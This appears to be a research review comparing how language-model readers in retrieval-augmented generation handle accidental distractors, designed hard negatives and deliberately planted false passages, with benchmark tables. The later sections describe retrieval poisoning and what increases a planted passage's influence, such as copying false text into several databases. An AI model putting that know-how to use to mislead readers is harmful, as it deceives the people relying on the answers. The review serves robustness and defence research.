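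Training with three random passages per example instead of one had helped Llama-2, but it lowered the average score of Llama-3, the stronger reader, from 48.3 to 47.0.

Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models need less training because their confidence better predicts whether they are right. On HotpotQA, untrained Llama-2's wrong answers had a slightly higher average token probability than its right ones (95.8% against 93.8%), while Llama-3's wrong answers had a lower one (91.3% against 97.5%). The Llama-2 figures are doubtful because only 3.3% of its answers were counted as right under exact match, which may have rejected many correct answers for their wording.

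The study supports simple fine-tuning for ordinary search results. It doesn't show that stronger readers resist distractors, because it doesn't include the scores with gold passages alone that we would need to calculate the loss from distraction.

### Designed distractors and strong reasoning models

NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues introduced in January 2026, tests models that have had no special training, using distractors chosen to be difficult. It has eleven tests, three for RAG and the rest for reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average falls from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard negatives, as mentioned earlier, and to 62.5 with unrelated chat histories. The drop with hard negatives is still large, from 80.2 to 57.0, with a plain average instead of the paper's harmonic mean.

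For most of the tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives. It was told to write a long document that fits the question's topic and style and makes the problem harder, without changing the correct answer. It then checked that each document left the question intact and didn't state or imply the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the examples. The three RAG tests, SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, use hard negatives from the original benchmarks. SealQA has questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, while the other two need facts from several documents.

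| Model | SealQA, clean | Hard negatives | MultihopRAG, clean | Hard negatives | MuSiQue, clean | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 37.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 41.5 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 22.2 |

Every score falls, but the size of the drop on each test depends on the model. Gemini-2.5-Pro loses 1.6 points on SealQA but about 50 on each of the other two tests. The open model gpt-oss-120b loses 23 points on SealQA but fewer than 5 on MultihopRAG. Developers therefore can't infer a model's robustness on one test from its robustness on another.

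Individual scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0% on MultihopRAG with hard negatives in the main results but 61.0% in the paper's training experiments, although it should be the same untrained model in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. On tests normally scored by accuracy, the researchers instead count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. They use eight attempts when the benchmark doesn't set a number.

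Longer reasoning didn't protect the models from distractors. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark they examined. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and on a simulated retail task. Because they compared answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. But a model that has already started to follow a distractor may also write more, so cutting its reasoning short wouldn't necessarily help.

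Among six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were generally somewhat more robust, but the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically. Giving models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on clean input but lowered them with all three kinds of noise. The researchers think agents rely on whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

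### Whole documents and newer models

NoisyBench's distractors are often very long, so length might explain some of the damage. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of topic. They asked each model 270 questions about 85 long documents, providing the source document alone and then with two or four more documents. The added documents were either on the source's topic but without the answer, or taken from the on-topic sets for other questions, which made them effectively random. All the added documents were 10 to 40 pages long. A language model judged the answers.

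| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and two on-topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and four on-topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding four on-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, or about 15 questions, while adding four random ones lowered it by 1.5. The difference between on-topic and random documents is statistically significant when the researchers pool the prompts with two and four added documents. Grok-4.3's score fell 6.2 points with four on-topic documents, but it fell more than half that much with random ones. Gemini-3.5-flash's score hardly changed.

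These losses are much smaller than those in NoisyBench, probably because Luo and colleagues searched mainly for documents similar to the source, which don't necessarily offer a wrong answer to a particular question. The comparison also uses only one run per prompt, and the on-topic documents were slightly longer than the random ones despite the matching.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents with charts and other visual content, includes a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. It compares answers based on the gold pages alone with those based on the top three retrieved pages. When those three included every gold page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models tested scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. When a gold page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. For these models, finding the evidence matters far more than removing the other pages.

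Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, lost 19.9 points even when it had all the gold pages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The difference between the model families suggests real progress, but *VELD-QA* took its unwanted pages from an ordinary search, so it doesn't test GPT-6 Astra on distractors designed to mislead it.

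Strong models can fail even when the search succeeds. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) examined failures on questions about recent changes. Of the GPT-5.4 failures it reviewed, 88.9% involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% involved an earlier one, with some involving both. These percentages are consistent with as few as 18 cases, so they don't establish how common each kind of mistake is. In *VELD-QA*, by contrast, GPT-5.4 scored 8.0 points lower than it did with gold pages, and missing pages accounted for 5.1 of those points. GPT-5.4 may handle extra pages well when it only has to find a value, and less well when it has to work out which of several reports is current.

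### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Ding and colleagues vary the training and keep ordinary retrieval, while Lee and colleagues mostly vary the distractors and test models as released. A strong model can gain little from elaborate training on ordinary search results and still lose many points when a passage closely imitates the evidence.

A test on ordinary retrieval results can also miss a benefit that appears only with hard distractors. When Amiraz and colleagues trained an 8B reader on especially misleading passages, its accuracy rose on prompts containing similar passages but fell on ordinary prompts.

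Lee and colleagues' training experiments partly combine stronger models with harder noise. With hard negatives, their evidence reward helped Qwen3-4B more than Qwen3-30B-A3B, another case of smaller gains for a stronger model. But the larger model still averaged only 44.4 after training, compared with 58.8 on clean input without training, so its smaller gain doesn't mean it had little room to improve.

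Neither study tests whether a developer with a strong model should train it on top retrieved passages or on harder ones. That would require training the same reader each way, then testing both versions with a fixed gold passage and several kinds of distractor.

### True passages that don't apply and passages that are false

Most of the distractors so far are accidental, such as a true passage about the wrong year, which a reader can reject by checking it against the question. That check may not catch tampering, where someone changes or plants a passage to support a false answer, because the passage can make a false statement about the right year.

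*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared true but inapplicable passages with false ones. One type of question asks for a US state's minimum wage on a given date. The inapplicable passage gives the wage for a different date, and the false passage assigns that same wage to the date in the question, so both lead to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, and counted only those that a model had answered correctly without passages.

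| Misleading passage | Chose its answer, passage alone | Chose its answer, gold passage added |
|---|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

With a gold passage present, the true distracting passage misled the models on only 0.9% of the questions, but the false one misled them on about a fifth. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, and 3.9% when the gold passage did. Each passage made only one claim, so the 0.9% probably understates the harm from long passages, where the mismatch is harder to notice.

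Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only passages that apply to the question, and to decline to answer if none do. This roughly halved the errors caused by the true passages on their own, mainly because the models declined much more often. It also lowered accuracy when the gold passage was present.

### Whether robustness carries over to tampering

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) tested one small reader on both problems, using Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on an ordinary laptop. Each question came with three passages, and the prompt told the reader to answer only from them or say that it lacked enough information. When all three passages were true but irrelevant, the reader declined in all 147 runs, which is perfect robustness to irrelevant text if declining counts as success.

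The reader did much worse when some retrieved passages contained false statements. The second column covers questions the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passages.

| Passages altered, out of three | No longer correct | Answer repeated the false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

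Many of the lost answers were refusals rather than false answers. If all three passages are wrong, refusing may be the best response for a system that must rely on its documents. But refusals weren't a reliable sign that the reader had detected the tampering, because more than half of the responses that repeated a false detail also gave no definite answer.

The reader's obedience to its prompt protected it from irrelevant passages but also prevented it from answering from memory. It got 83.7% right with no passages and a prompt that allowed answers from memory, compared with 77.6% with unaltered retrieved passages. The study covers only 37 distinct questions, and the true value behind the 72.0% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The study replaces an earlier version in which a programming error put an altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino withdrew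 several of that version's claims, including a ranking of the kinds of alteration.

*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), a larger test, found wide differences between models. A language model wrote several versions of a reference document for each of 700 multiple-choice questions. The table averages results across three levels of severity for the filler and the false answers. In the last column, the search covered both correct and corrupted documents, and about 79% of what it returned was corrupted.

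| Reader | No passages | Correct documents | On-topic filler | False answers | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that off-topic content is easier to discard than fluent misinformation. The filler scores are weak evidence for this, because the filler documents evidently still contained most of the answers. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B could not have scored 94% on the questions when it could answer only 42% of them from memory. The scores therefore show that models can find an answer among filler, which is easier than rejecting a passage that lacks one.

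Qwen3-32B had more of the answers stored than Claude Opus 4.6 and did equally well with correct documents and filler, but it scored 45 points lower when the documents contained false answers. Neither stored knowledge nor success with harmless text predicted how a model would respond to false text. Part of Claude's advantage could come from familiarity, since another Claude model wrote the corrupted documents.

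### Instructions, training and reliance on evidence

A reader's instructions also affect how often it follows false evidence. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study despite its similar name, changed one statement in a supporting passage so that the passage gave a wrong answer. It then counted how often fifteen systems adopted that answer on questions they had answered correctly without passages. One prompt allowed the system to prefer its own knowledge, and the other told it to treat the documents as the main source even if they seemed mistaken. The figures below are averages on TriviaQA.

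| Systems | Own knowledge allowed | Documents take priority |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through online services | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.6, one of the first group, adopted the false answer 8.3% of the time under the first prompt and 20.3% under the second. Strong models are therefore harder to mislead, but they can still be misled, and an instruction to trust the documents removes much of their advantage. A company that wants every answer to come from its manuals may still need that instruction, for example because the manuals have changed since the model was trained, but the accuracy of the answers then depends more on keeping false text out of the manuals.

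The search agents are the closest comparison here to readers with RAG training. They were more accurate than the small open models when the evidence was unaltered (about 83% against 79%), but they adopted false answers more often. Training a model to rely on search results may make it more useful when the results are true, but also easier to mislead when they are false. Zhou and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the underlying models differ and each system has its own set of eligible questions.

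None of these tampering studies compares a reader trained on accidental distractors with its untrained version on false passages. The closest evidence is that ATM's reader, which was trained on fabricated passages, beat the larger RetRobust on Natural Questions when the prompt contained such passages. This suggests that training on accidental noise is a poor substitute for training on fabrications, although the two readers' training also differed in other ways.

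RAFT seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because its distractors are other documents rather than false versions of the gold passage. Training on them doesn't teach a model to reject a false passage that answers the question directly.

The gains from filtering may hold up better. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested systems that assess each document before answering. The systems could easily separate the evidence from passages belonging to other questions. They had more difficulty with generated passages that contained a plausible wrong answer, but assessing the documents still improved the answers.

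*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) tested 432 system configurations and found that dense retrievers were generally more robust than BM25 to planted passages. This can reverse the pattern for accidental noise, where mistakes by e5, a dense retriever, did more harm than BM25's. Retrieving more passages made a planted one more likely to reach the reader model. Copying the false text into several databases increased its influence, while adding clean sources could reduce it. A developer worried about tampering may therefore gain more from adding an independent second source than from another round of training on irrelevant passages.
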